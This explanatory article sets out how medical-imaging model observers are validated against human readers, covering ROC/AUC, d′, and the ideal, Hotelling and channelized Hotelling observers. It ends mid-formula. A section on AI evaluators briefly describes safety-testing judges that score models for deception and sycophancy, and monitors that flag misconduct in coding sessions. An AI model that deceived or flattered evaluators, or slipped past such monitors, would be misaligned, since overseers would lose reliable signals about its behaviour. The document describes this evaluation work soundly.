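# Validating machine observers as substitutes for human judgment: medical imaging and AI evaluators

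## What is a machine observer, and how is its judgment scored?

A machine observer is an algorithm that makes a judgment in place of a person. Since the 1980s, imaging scientists have used *model observers*, which perform a defined task on medical images, such as finding a tumour. Their success rate measures the quality of the images. AI developers use *AI evaluators*, which are AI systems that score or label AI output.

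In both fields, human judgment is the reference, but it is costly, slow and inconsistent. A trial of a new scanner needs many images to distinguish a real difference from chance, and it needs readers, the radiologists or trained non-physicians who interpret the images. Readers also disagree with one another. In a published study cited by Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction*, readers' accuracy ranged from 0.631 to 0.905, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even a single reader may judge the same image differently on two occasions. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026) likewise describes human ratings of AI output as costly, slow and hard to scale, with differences between annotators that make the resulting metrics unstable. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*,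 gives the cost of expert ratings as a main reason developers turn to large language models (LLMs), which produce ratings quickly and cheaply.

An experiment to test whether machine judgments can replace human ones needs a way to score a judge. Imaging science has a well-developed method, which begins with a definition of image quality.

### Image quality as performance on a task

Physicians order a scan to answer a question about a patient. On the task-based view, an image is good to the extent that an observer, human or machine, can use it to answer that question. In *Objective task-based evaluation of artificial intelligence-based medical imaging methods*, Jha, Myers and colleagues (2021) list four elements an investigator must specify: the task, the population of patients (and how the scanner images them), the observer, and the figure of merit, which is the number that summarizes the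 observer's performance.

*Need for Objective Task-based Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Denoising Methods* (Yu, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) uses all four elements to test a neural network that removes noise from heart scans taken at a reduced radiation dose. The task was to decide whether part of the heart muscle had reduced blood flow. The population was 4,800 simulated patients of varying build, half of them with such a defect. A simulated scanner imaged them at the normal dose and at four lower doses. The observer was a model observer that earlier studies had validated against people on this kind of task. The figure of merit was the area under the ROC curve, explained below. Changing any of these elements may change the conclusion about the network, since a setting that works well for large defects may blur away small ones.

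Developers of imaging software more often measure fidelity, that is, how closely a processed image resembles a reference image. One common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For a processed image *ŷ* and a reference *y*, it takes the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels, and sets it against the range *R* of pixel values in the reference:

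$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{R^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

The result is in decibels, and higher is better. The structural similarity index (SSIM) was meant to come nearer to perceived quality. As *Layer Selection in Feature-Based Losses Affects Image Quality and Microstructural Consistency* (2026) gives it, the index combines the mean brightness μ of the two images, their variances σ² and their covariance:

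$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_y\mu_{\hat y} + c_1}{\mu_y^2+\mu_{\hat y}^2+c_1} \times \frac{2\sigma_{y\hat y} + c_2}{\sigma_y^2+\sigma_{\hat y}^2+c_2}$$

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are small constants. Identical images score 1.

Neither formula includes a task, so PSNR can rise even when processing removes a lesion. Suppose an image has 256 × 256 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its PSNR against a noise-free reference is about 26 decibels. If a program halves the noise but also erases a 20-pixel lesion that differs from its surroundings by 0.2, the PSNR rises to about 32 decibels. Losing the lesion lowers the PSNR by less than a tenth of a decibel, because the lesion covers only 20 of the image's 65,536 pixels.

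Something similar happened in the heart study. The denoised scans scored significantly better on SSIM and root mean squared error (which ranks images as PSNR does) at every reduced dose and for every type of defect, but the model observer detected defects no better than before. Yu and colleagues found that the network reduced the noise but also reduced the average difference between scans with and without a defect. It erased real defects in some images and created false ones in others.

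The 2026 study by Yu and colleagues, on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), found more mixed results. The task, a test of resolution, was to tell a short line from a pair of neighbouring dots in simulated brain scans made from a fraction of the usual data. With about a sixteenth of the data, a neural network raised PSNR from 26.6 to 33.5 decibels compared with conventional processing, but performance on the task stayed level or fell slightly for most signal lengths. With about a fifth of the data, PSNR rose from 28.4 to 33.9 decibels and SSIM from 0.68 to 0.82, and the shortest signals became easier to tell apart. The fidelity measures and performance on these signals therefore improved together. But for signals 4 mm long, the area under the ROC curve was still about 25% lower than with a full scan, a loss that could not be inferred from the rise in PSNR.

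Asking readers whether they like the images does not solve the problem. Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a study of liver scans in which three readers gave AI-processed images a mean quality score of 3.6 out of 5, against 3.4 for conventional ones. With the conventional images the readers found 159 of 161 metastases; with the images they preferred, they found 136. (The AI images also came from a lower radiation dose, so the study cannot say how much of the loss is due to the AI.)

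Fidelity measures often do rise and fall with diagnostic accuracy when the processing is simpler and linear. *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising* (2021) found that denoising can destroy information a task requires, and that its effect depends in a complicated way on the network, the task and the observer. Task-based assessment also has drawbacks, because it takes a great deal of labour and, as Delfino and colleagues point out, good performance on one task often leaves performance on the next unknown.

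### Scoring a detection task

The simplest task is to decide whether an image contains a signal, such as a lesion. Images with and without the signal have the same kind of background and noise. A model observer computes a single number from each image, called the decision variable, which tends to be higher when the signal is present. The investigator then picks a threshold, and every image with a decision variable above it counts as "signal present".

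Noise makes the two sets of numbers overlap, so every threshold produces some errors. Suppose the numbers average 0 for signal-absent images and 1 for signal-present images, and both sets follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 0.5 detects 69% of the signals (the true-positive fraction) but also gives false alarms on 31% of the signal-absent images (the false-positive fraction). Raising the threshold to 1.5 reduces false alarms to 7% and detections to 31%. Changing the threshold alters the balance between missed signals and false alarms, but not how well the observer separates the two kinds of image.

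Investigators separate skill from caution by plotting the true-positive fraction against the false-positive fraction for every possible threshold. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it, the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. People can produce a curve too if they rate images on a scale. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk* applied cut-offs to mammogram ratings from 10 to 90 in steps of 10, and each cut-off gave one point on the curve.

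A quicker way to test people is a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC), in which the observer sees two images, one with the signal and one without, and must say which has it. The ten participants in *Human observer performance on in-plane digital breast tomosynthesis images* did this with X-ray slices of the breast, where the signal was a small sphere. The test doesn't require a threshold because the observer only has to choose the image with the higher value of the decision variable.

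The proportion of correct choices equals the AUC. Suppose a signal-absent image has the value *r*. The observer chooses correctly if the paired signal-present image has a value above *r*, and the probability of that is the true-positive fraction at threshold *r*. Averaging this fraction over all signal-absent images is the same as averaging it along the false-positive axis, which gives the area under the curve. Yu and colleagues relied on this equality when they tested their readers with forced choices and described their model observer by its AUC.

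The remaining measure is the detectability index, d′ ("d-prime"): the distance between the mean responses to signal-present and signal-absent images, in standard deviations. In the example above it is 1. When both sets of responses are normal with equal spread,

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The √2 enters because a forced choice depends on the difference between two noisy responses, and that difference has √2 times the spread of either one. A d′ of 1 therefore means 76% correct. Yamamoto (2026), in *Error Injection in Task-Based Image Quality Pipelines*, equates a d′ of about 2 with roughly 92% correct, which agrees with the formula.

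| 2AFC proportion correct (= AUC) | d′ |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0 |
| 75% | 0.95 |
| 90% | 1.8 |
| 95% | 2.3 |
| 99% | 3.3 |

Raising AUC from 0.95 to 0.99 takes as large a gain in d′ as raising it from 0.5 (guessing) to 0.75, so two observers with similar AUCs near the top of the scale may differ considerably in how well they separate the images. The readers mentioned earlier had AUCs from 0.631 to 0.905, which correspond to d′ values of about 0.5 and 1.9. These conversions assume that responses are normally distributed. If they aren't, AUC is still the proportion of correct choices, but AUC and d′ may rank two systems differently.

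### What the observer knows beforehand

Looking for a lesion of known size in a known place is easier than searching for one that could be anywhere, so imaging scientists state what the observer knows about the signal and the background. A signal is *known exactly* if the observer has its full description, including size, shape, brightness and position. It is *known statistically* if the observer knows only how these properties vary from case to case. The same terms apply to the background, and the combinations are abbreviated, so SKE/BKS means "signal known exactly, background known statistically". Jha and colleagues warn that "known exactly" does not mean uniform. A patchy background is known exactly if the observer has its value at every point, even though noise still makes each image different. They also describe an intermediate case in which the lesion changes from image to image but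 the observer always learns beforehand what to look for and where.

In the clinic, both signal and background are known only statistically. Early studies used exactly known signals on uniform backgrounds, but according to *State of the art in the task-based assessment of medical imaging systems* (2023), investigators soon found that conclusions from such stylized images did not generalize well to more complex ones. The heart study falls between these two cases because its observer knew the defect exactly but the anatomy only statistically. In the MRI study, both signal and background varied.

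### Measuring information or predicting people

Investigators use model observers for two purposes. One is to measure how much information about the task the data contain, which designers of scanner hardware want to know. For this, Jha and colleagues recommend an optimal observer such as the ideal observer, which uses all the statistical information in the data and so sets the upper limit on performance. They would apply it to the raw measurements so that the result does not depend on the software that turns them into an image.

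The other purpose is to predict how well people will perform, which matters for software whose output a radiologist will look at. This requires an *anthropomorphic* observer, which its designers have built or tuned to perform as people do, including their inefficiency. A model observer that outperforms every radiologist may be excellent for measuring information but useless for predicting human performance. Yu and colleagues explain that if they had trained their observer on every inserted signal, including those too small or faint for a person to see, it might have done far better than readers, and nobody could have used its gains and losses to infer those of readers.

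### AI evaluators

Many AI evaluators are language models that receive an AI output with instructions for judging it, often a written rubric, and return a score or a label. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". Other evaluators are reward models, which developers train to produce a score directly. Such evaluators have three main uses in alignment work, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

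Some machine observers score safety evaluations of AI models. In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Petri, a set of open-source tools for testing language models for tendencies such as deception, sycophancy and cooperation with harmful requests. A researcher describes a scenario in plain language, an "auditor" model acts it out with the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcript on several dimensions. Anthropic says these scores also put the most worrying transcripts first for people to review. The company has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other researchers test the judges themselves. *AICompanionBench* (2026) measures how well a range of language models classify unsafe exchanges in real conversations between people and AI companions.

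AI evaluators also supply reward in training. The evaluator scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the evaluator's faults can pass into the model. *CDRRM* (2026), which proposes rubrics as a remedy, lists several of these faults: evaluators are influenced by the order and length of the answers, and may contradict themselves when they assess the same answer again.

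Finally, they monitor systems already in use. IT Brief UK, a trade news site, reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had run such a monitor over tens of millions of its internal coding sessions in five months, more than any team of human raters could read.

The four elements of task-based assessment also apply to AI evaluators. For a monitor, the task is to decide whether a session contains misconduct. The population is the sessions that the company's systems produce, most of which are harmless. The observer is the language model together with its instructions, since the same model may give different verdicts under a different rubric. The figure of merit can still be based on the ROC curve, which plots the share of bad sessions flagged against the share of harmless ones flagged. A rater or reward model that picks the better of two answers is making a forced choice.

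Often there is no independent right answer to score a judgment against. In a simulated scan, the investigator knows where the lesion is because they put it there, and in a patient, a biopsy may settle whether one is present. But whether a reply is deceptive or merely mistaken, or which of two answers is more helpful, can usually be checked only against the opinions of human raters, so the figure of merit measures agreement with them. Kim observes that developers typically offer only these agreement figures to justify replacing human ratings.

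## What is the best possible observer, and why does it not predict people?

In a simulated scan, the investigator can often work out how likely each possible image was. Those probabilities determine the best performance any observer could reach on the task, which serves as a fixed standard for both people and algorithms.

### The ideal observer

Let *g* stand for an image, written as the list of its pixel values. Some images arise mostly when the signal is present and others mostly when it is absent. The *likelihood ratio* compares the two probabilities:

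$$\Lambda(g)=\frac{p(g\mid H_1)}{p(g\mid H_0)}$$

The numerator is the probability of getting this image when the signal is present (hypothesis H₁), and the denominator is its probability when the signal is absent (H₀). The ideal observer uses Λ as its decision variable. The logarithm of Λ works equally well because it ranks the images the same way.

No other rule can detect more signals at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose an investigator accepts false alarms on 10% of signal-absent images and must list the images to call "signal present". Each image *g* on the list adds *p*(*g*|H₀) to the false-alarm rate and *p*(*g*|H₁) to the detection rate. The best list therefore starts with the images that have the highest likelihood ratios, because they add the most detections per false alarm, and continues in descending order until the false-alarm rate reaches 10%. Any other list with the same false-alarm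 rate replaces some of these images with images of lower ratio, so it cannot detect more signals. The argument works for every false-alarm rate, so no observer working from the same data can have an ROC curve that rises above the ideal observer's at any point, or a larger AUC.

The hard part is finding the probabilities. If the signal and background are known exactly, only the noise varies, and the physics of the scanner supplies its distribution. If the anatomy varies too, the ideal observer must average over every background *b* that could lie behind the image, weighting each by how probable it is given the image:

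$$\Lambda(g)=\int \Lambda(g\mid b)\;p(b\mid g,H_0)\,db$$

Rahman, Yu and Jha (2022), in *Ideal-Observer Computation with Anthropomorphic Phantoms Using Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, estimated this average for simulated heart scans. They generated 10,000 anatomies with realistic heights and heart sizes. Their program then moved step by step through combinations of anatomy and tracer uptake, spending most of its time on those that fitted the scan, and averaged the likelihood ratios along the way. The estimate took about 4 million steps to stabilize, even though each scan covered only one slice of the body from three angles.

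The method can be checked by averaging Λ over signal-absent images. The average must be exactly 1, because multiplying *p*(*g*|H₁)/*p*(*g*|H₀) by *p*(*g*|H₀) leaves *p*(*g*|H₁), which sums to 1 over all images. Rahman and colleagues obtained 0.913. They also found that the AUC rose as they added anatomies, so an estimate from a small collection of anatomies may fall below the true limit.

Myers, Wagner and colleagues (1994) had met a similar problem in *Human and Quasi-Bayesian Observers of Images Limited by Quantum Noise, Object Variability*. They tested people on computed tomography (CT) images made from only eight X-ray views, and had to approximate the ideal observer because the reconstruction software was nonlinear. At some software settings, people detected faint discs as well as the approximation did. Since people fall well short of the ideal observer even in the simplest tasks, Myers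 and colleagues suspected that their approximation did too.

### The best linear observer

Finding the best *linear* observer is easier. A linear observer multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its decision variable is *t* = *w*ᵀ*g*, where the list of weights *w* is the *template*. The Hotelling observer is the linear observer with the highest d′, which for a linear observer is the signal-to-noise ratio of *t*.

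To calculate its template, an investigator needs only two statistics. One is the mean signal Δḡ, which is the average signal-present image minus the average signal-absent image. The other is the covariance matrix *K*, which records how much each pixel varies and how each pair of pixels varies together. If the two classes of image have different covariances, *K* is their average. A template *w* separates the mean responses by *w*ᵀΔḡ, and its responses have variance *w*ᵀ*Kw*, so

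$$d'^2=\frac{(w^{T}\Delta\bar g)^2}{w^{T}Kw}$$

Doubling every weight leaves this ratio unchanged. An investigator can therefore fix *w*ᵀΔḡ at 1 and look for the weights with the smallest variance. At the minimum, no small change of weights that keeps *w*ᵀΔḡ at 1 can reduce *w*ᵀ*Kw*, which requires *Kw* to be proportional to Δḡ. The solution, and the d′ that results from substituting it into the formula above, are

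$$w=K^{-1}\Delta\bar g,\qquad d'^2=\Delta\bar g^{T}K^{-1}\Delta\bar g$$

The Hotelling observer is also the ideal observer when pixel values follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution with the same covariance in both classes. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

$$\log\Lambda=\tfrac12(g-\bar g_0)^TK^{-1}(g-\bar g_0)-\tfrac12(g-\bar g_1)^TK^{-1}(g-\bar g_1)$$

where ḡ₀ and ḡ₁ are the two mean images. Multiplying out gives *g*ᵀ*K*⁻¹*g* in both halves with opposite signs, so it cancels. What remains is Δḡᵀ*K*⁻¹*g* plus a constant, which is the Hotelling decision variable. This covers the common laboratory task of finding a known signal in Gaussian noise, and *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* uses exactly this weighted sum as its ideal observer.

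In other tasks the two observers can differ a great deal. Suppose a lesion may appear at any of 100 places. The mean signal is then spread faintly over all of them, and a single template built from it works badly. The ideal observer in effect examines each place separately. Myers and colleagues cite a proof by Nolte and Jaarsma that applying one template for each possible signal and taking the largest response comes close to the ideal here.

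### Prewhitening, in two pixels

Noise is *white* when every pixel varies equally and independently of the others. Multiplying by *K*⁻¹ corrects for noise that is not white. In effect, the Hotelling observer first transforms the image to make its noise white, which is called *prewhitening*, and then compares the result with a signal transformed in the same way.

The *nonprewhitening matched filter* leaves out the correction and uses the mean signal itself as its template, *w* = Δḡ. *A practical approach to the spatial‐domain calculation of nonprewhitening model observers* describes it as an observer that cannot decorrelate the noise. Putting this template into the general formula for d′² gives

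$$d'^2=\frac{(\Delta\bar g^{T}\Delta\bar g)^2}{\Delta\bar g^{T}K\,\Delta\bar g}$$

An image of two pixels is enough to show the difference. The signal adds 1 to the first pixel and nothing to the second, so Δḡ = (1, 0). The noise in each pixel has variance 1, and the correlation between the two is 0.8:

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad K^{-1}=\frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.8\\-0.8&1\end{pmatrix}$$

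The nonprewhitening filter uses only the first pixel. Its d′ is 1, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.76. The Hotelling template is proportional to (1, −0.8), so this observer subtracts 0.8 times the second pixel from the first. The second pixel contains no signal, but its noise is correlated with the noise in the first. The subtraction therefore leaves the signal at 1 and cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.36, which is a standard deviation of 0.6. This raises d′ to 1/0.6 = 1.67 and the AUC to 0.88.

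For example, suppose the pixels average zero without a signal, and in one image they read 1.2 and 1.5. The first pixel alone suggests a signal, since 1.2 is closer to 1 than to 0. But the high second pixel suggests that noise has raised both, and 1.2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0, the average for an image without a signal.

Investigators compare observers by their *efficiency*, the square of the ratio of their d′ values. The nonprewhitening filter has an efficiency of (1.0/1.67)² = 0.36 here. Averaging *n* independent images of the same scene multiplies d′² by *n*, so the filter needs about 2.8 images to do what the ideal observer does with one.

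### How people compare

In 1981, Burgess, Wagner, Jennings and Barlow measured human efficiency in white noise. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* describes the three patterns they used: a blurred spot, a patch of stripes that fades at the edges, and two cycles of a wave. Participants judged differences in contrast between patterns that were strong enough to see. Efficiency was about 50%, ranging from 20% to 70%. Myers and colleagues give 30–50% for various detection and discrimination tasks.

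At 50% efficiency, a person has about 71% of the ideal d′. If the ideal observer chooses correctly 92% of the time in a forced choice, the person does so 84% of the time. As long as efficiency stays roughly constant, an image that is better for the ideal observer will also be better for the person, so this shortfall does little harm to prediction. In experiments with simple tasks in white noise, the ideal observer predicted human performance well in this sense. But the ideal, Hotelling and nonprewhitening templates are the same in white noise, so these experiments could not show whether people prewhiten.

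Efficiency also depends on contrast. In an experiment by Kersten and colleagues, participants compared discs of light with starting contrasts from 5% to 43%. Their efficiency fell to about 10% in some conditions, mostly those with high starting contrast.

**CT noise.** A CT scanner computes each image from X-ray projections, and the conventional calculation amplifies fine detail, including noise. The noise power rises in proportion to spatial frequency (the fineness of the detail), so its graph is a ramp. Myers and colleagues report that human efficiency in such noise is only about 20%. They also describe an experiment in which noise power rose as the first, second, third or fourth power of frequency, and people fell further behind the ideal observer with each step. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* also found that people used ramp-spectrum images inefficiently when they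 judged features of simulated lesions, with efficiency below 20% throughout one task. The relatively high contrast of the lesions may be part of the reason.

People seem to do little to correct for this kind of noise, so an observer that doesn't correct for it either predicts their performance better. *Optimization of Low‐Contrast Detectability in Abdominal Imaging* cites many studies in which the nonprewhitening observer correlated well with human accuracy in CT. This observer had a reputation for overrating iterative reconstruction, a newer method of computing CT images. *Nonprewhitening model observers in the Fourier and spatial domain* traced the problem to a shortcut in the calculation. The shortcut works with spatial frequencies and assumes a linear system with the same noise properties everywhere, and its results became less accurate as the iterative processing became stronger. The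 observer agreed very well with human readers when it was calculated directly from the pixels.

**Lumpy backgrounds.** Real tissue is uneven, and the unevenness differs between patients, which adds another source of noise. Rolland and Barrett (1992) simulated it with random backgrounds of soft, overlapping lumps. The signal was a blurred spot of known shape and position, seen through a pinhole camera. Participants rated how sure they were that the spot was present on a six-point scale. The experimenters varied the strength of the lumps, the exposure time and the size of the pinhole.

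People were only about 10% as efficient as the Hotelling observer, but their performance varied with exposure time and pinhole size in much the same way. The nonprewhitening filter made two distinctive predictions: performance would level off at long exposures, and it would drop steeply as the lumps grew stronger. Neither matched human performance.

The two-pixel example shows where these predictions come from. Suppose the noise variance of 1 in each pixel has two sources. A lump that covers both pixels contributes 0.8, and photon noise, which is independent in each pixel, contributes 0.2. The correlation is then 0.8, as before. Quadrupling the exposure cuts the photon noise variance, relative to the signal, to 0.05, but the lump is part of the patient, so its variance stays at 0.8.

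| Two-pixel image | Hotelling d′ | Nonprewhitening d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Lumps 0.8, photon noise 0.2 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| Four times the exposure (photon noise 0.05) | 3.21 | 1.08 |
| Four times the lump variance (lumps 3.2) | 1.60 | 0.54 |

The nonprewhitening filter can't exceed a d′ of 1.12, however long the exposure, because it never removes the lumps. The Hotelling observer uses the neighbouring pixel to subtract them. In Rolland and Barrett's larger images, its template had a positive centre and a negative surround, so it compared a spot with the tissue around it, and people apparently do something similar.

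Burgess proposed a rival model that applies a filter imitating the eye's sensitivity to different spatial frequencies, then a nonprewhitening filter. Myers and colleagues pointed out that the two models should differ at long exposures. The Hotelling template changes with the exposure, but Burgess's filter is fixed, so his model's performance should eventually level off. They called for experiments on conditions where the models disagree, because a task that both models fit can't show which is right.

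In 1997, Burgess and his co-workers published more precise measurements that fitted neither model. The images combined white noise with a smooth random background, and no nonprewhitening model could reproduce the results. Two versions of the Hotelling observer that received the image through a set of spatial-frequency filters, or channels, did fit, which suggests that people partly prewhiten.

| Known signal in | Human efficiency | Simple observer that tracked people |
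|---|---|---|
| White noise | about 50% | Ideal, Hotelling and nonprewhitening (identical here) |
| CT noise | about 20% | Nonprewhitening |
| Lumpy background | about 10%, relative to Hotelling | Hotelling, in the 1992 experiment |

Partial prewhitening would explain why no single observer works in every row. Lumps are coarse, so an observer can reduce their effect by giving less weight to coarse detail and comparing the spot with its immediate surroundings. CT noise, by contrast, is weakest at the coarsest scales, so the ideal observer relies heavily on them. Human vision appears to work through channels that each combine a band of frequencies, and these channels respond poorly to the coarsest detail. A person who can't adjust the weights within a band, or see much below the lowest band, can't make the correction that CT noise requires.

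People also lose efficiency for reasons unrelated to correlated noise. They are quite good at detecting a regular grid of bright points in noise, perhaps by checking one small area after another, but their performance fell sharply when experimenters shifted each point at random around its usual place. Myers and colleagues report similar falls for large random dot patterns, mirror symmetry and diffuse liver disease, and suggest that people lack the memory or time for the calculation. Uncertainty alone does not explain these falls, because people remained about 50% efficient compared with an ideal observer facing the same uncertainty when the signal was one of several compact shapes.

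### Why processing can help people but not the ideal observer

If people lose information that is present in the image, software may be able to present it in a form they can use. The ideal observer cannot benefit in this way. Let *Y* be the answer to the task (signal present or absent), *X* the original image and *M* any processed version of it. The *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, is

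$$I(Y;M)\le I(Y;X)$$

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much knowing the image reduces uncertainty about the answer. The same limit holds for the ideal observer's AUC, and the reason is simple. An observer with the original image could always run the processing software as its first step and then do whatever an observer of the processed image would do. If processing made a higher score possible, that score would already have been possible with the original.

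Suppose software subtracts 0.8 times the second pixel from the first in the two-pixel image and leaves the second unchanged. Anyone can reverse this step, so the ideal d′ stays at 1.67. But the nonprewhitening filter, which uses only the first pixel, now also reaches 1.67 instead of 1.0, because the software has already done the prewhitening. If the software instead replaces both pixels with their average, no one can recover the original values. The signal shrinks to 0.5 while the noise still has a standard deviation of 0.95, so even the ideal observer's d′ falls to 0.53.

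People can gain in the same way as the filter. Myers and colleagues describe an experiment by Rolland and colleagues with an imaging system that spread part of the light from each point over a wide area. Much of the signal became a large, faint haze, which people used inefficiently. Processing that concentrated the signal again greatly improved their performance.

*Observer-usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (Lu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) proposes predictive V-information, a measure of the information in an image that a specified family of observers can use at best. The family might be all the classifiers that a given neural network could implement. Mutual information instead measures what is available to an observer that makes the best possible use of the image. Processing an image cannot raise its mutual information, but it can raise predictive V-information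 if it suits the observers in the family. In simulated MRI tasks, predictive V-information generally rose and fell with AUC, and it still showed differences when AUC was close to its maximum. Predicting human performance with it would require a model of human limitations, because the measure does not specify which family people belong to.

### Hardware and software need different observers

The ideal observer suits hardware design because no later software can restore what a scanner's detectors and collimators fail to record. If the full ideal observer is too hard to compute, the Hotelling observer can often replace it. In a pinhole camera, for example, a wide hole admits more photons but blurs the image, so the designer must compromise. Myers and colleagues found that the best hole became smaller as the background became lumpier, and that the same hole size could maximize both human and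 Hotelling performance. The Hotelling observer was therefore a useful guide even though people were only a tenth as efficient.

Hardware that captures the most information may still produce images that people cannot read well. When human performance falls far below ideal performance, Myers and colleagues suggest that the designer could change the hardware to suit human vision, process the images, or let a machine help with the task or take it over.

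The ideal observer is a poor guide for choosing image-processing software. Reversible filters leave its performance unchanged, and filters that destroy relevant information lower it. A designer who relied on it would never have a reason to process an image, even where processing would let radiologists find more lesions. Choosing software for human viewers requires an observer that prewhitens about as badly as people do.

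## How is a model observer made to perform like a person?

Human readers correct only partly for correlated noise, and they respond inconsistently even to the information they use. To imitate the first shortcoming, designers of anthropomorphic observers restrict what the observer can extract from an image, usually with a set of filters called channels. To imitate the second, they add random noise to the observer's responses.

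### The channelized Hotelling observer

The most widely used observer of this kind is the channelized Hotelling observer (CHO), a Hotelling observer that sees each image only through its channels. The breast study described earlier, *Human observer performance on in-plane digital breast tomosynthesis images*, used one with ten channels to detect a 1 mm sphere in images of 128 × 128 pixels. The procedure has six steps:

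1. Multiply the image, pixel by pixel, by the pattern of weights that makes up the first channel, and add up the products. Do the same for every other channel. The 16,384 pixels of an image *g* become ten numbers, *v* = *Tg*, where each row of the matrix *T* is one channel.
2. From training images with and without the signal, estimate the mean difference in channel outputs, Δv̄, and their covariance matrix *K*ᵥ, averaged over the two classes. The breast study used 500 pairs of images for the covariance and another 500 for the means.
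3. Calculate the template *w* = *K*ᵥ⁻¹Δv̄. This is the Hotelling formula with channel outputs in place of pixels.
4. Give each new image a score, *t* = *w*ᵀ*v*. The study used 100 new pairs.
5. Add a random number, the internal noise, to each score.
6. Calculate d′ from the noisy scores, or compare them pair by pair and count the correct choices.

Channels also make the calculation practical. The covariance matrix of 16,384 pixels has about 134 million distinct entries, and an estimate made from fewer images than pixels cannot be inverted. The covariance matrix of ten channel outputs has only 55 distinct entries, and a few hundred images are enough to estimate them. The template still varies with the choice of training images, so the breast study trained ten observers and averaged their results.

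### What the channels imitate

Each channel imitates one of the frequency bands of human vision. A common way to build one is to subtract a narrow bell curve from a wider one, which leaves the band between the two. Racine, Ryckx and colleagues (2018), in *Task-based quantification of image quality using a model observer in abdominal CT*, used ten of these difference-of-Gaussians channels. The response of channel *j* to spatial frequency ρ is

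$$C_j(\rho)=\exp\!\left[-\frac12\left(\frac{\rho}{Q\sigma_j}\right)^2\right]-\exp\!\left[-\frac12\left(\frac{\rho}{\sigma_j}\right)^2\right]$$

Here σⱼ sets the position of the band and *Q* = 1.67 sets its width. The first channel has σ₁ = 0.005 cycles per pixel, and each later σ is 1.4 times the one before. With these values, each channel responds most strongly at about 1.8 times its σ, so the first is most sensitive to patterns that repeat about every 112 pixels and the tenth to patterns that repeat about every 5 pixels.

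The formula resembles human vision in three ways. At zero frequency both exponentials equal 1 and cancel, so the channels do not respond to the overall brightness of the image. The bands widen in proportion to their frequency. The bands are also few and overlap. Racine and colleagues say such channels represent the spatial selectivity of the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. The imitation is rough because these channels respond equally to stripes in every direction, whereas many cells in that area respond most strongly to stripes in a particular direction. Some designers use Gabor channels, which are also tuned to a particular direction.

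Channels make an observer prewhiten imperfectly because it receives only the sum of the frequency components in each channel. Suppose a signal has four components, each of strength 1, in independent noise with variances of 1, 3, 9 and 27. The Hotelling observer gives the less noisy components more weight and reaches a d′ of 1.22. The nonprewhitening filter weights all four equally and reaches only 0.63. If the first two components share one channel and the last two share another, a channelized observer can give the first channel more weight, but it can't weight the components within a channel separately. Its d′ is 1.05, between the other two.

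In *Addition of a channel mechanism to the ideal-observer model* (1987), Kyle Myers and Harrison Barrett introduced the idea of giving the ideal observer frequency-selective channels like those in human vision. Several groups had already found that the nonprewhitening observer predicted human performance well in correlated noise, which suggested that people don't prewhiten. The channels could explain why.

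The experiments with lumpy backgrounds made this explanation more attractive, because people in them behaved more like the Hotelling observer than like the nonprewhitening one. Yao and Barrett (1992), in *Predicting human performance by a channelized Hotelling observer model*, showed that a single model could account for both results. The CHO behaves approximately like the nonprewhitening observer on a uniform background with noise correlated by filtering, and approximately like the Hotelling observer on an uneven background without filtering. It also agreed well with people on images that had both an uneven background and filtering, where both older models failed.

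### Channels that only save computation

Other channels are not based on human vision. Gallas and Barrett (2003), in *Validating the use of channels to estimate the ideal linear observer*, used a CHO as a manageable substitute for the full Hotelling observer. Good channels for this purpose lose as little information as possible. Laguerre-Gauss channels, which are bell curves multiplied by polynomials to form concentric rings, suit a round signal in a background with no preferred direction. The best linear template is then also round, and a modest number of rings can reproduce it.

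The breast study used both Laguerre-Gauss and difference-of-Gaussians channels. For the Laguerre-Gauss channels, the researchers tried bell-curve widths from 3 to 80 pixels in each condition and kept the width that gave the highest d′. They left the difference-of-Gaussians channels at values from earlier work. The difference-of-Gaussians observer generally had the lower d′ because its channels suppress the coarse part of the signal, but without added internal noise it still outperformed the human participants.

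Investigators call both of these algorithms a CHO, so the name does not indicate whether an observer is meant to measure information or to predict human performance. Neural networks can also serve either purpose. Zhou, Li and Anastasio (2019), in *Approximating the Ideal Observer and Hotelling Observer for Binary Signal Detection Tasks*, trained them on labelled images to estimate the upper limits on performance, without trying to imitate a reader.

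### Internal noise

Unlike a human reader, a model observer with a fixed template always gives the same image the same score. Adding internal noise to the model's decision variable removes this difference. *A practical approach to the spatial‐domain calculation of nonprewhitening model observers* lists possible sources of the variation in human scores, from the imperfect sensitivity of the cone cells in the retina to noise in the decision. Investigators mostly treat internal noise as a single adjustable quantity that represents everything the rest of the model leaves out.

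Its effect on d′ is easy to work out. Suppose the decision variable has a standard deviation σ because of noise in the images, and the investigator adds independent noise with a standard deviation of ασ. The variances add up to σ²(1 + α²), while the distance between the means stays the same, so

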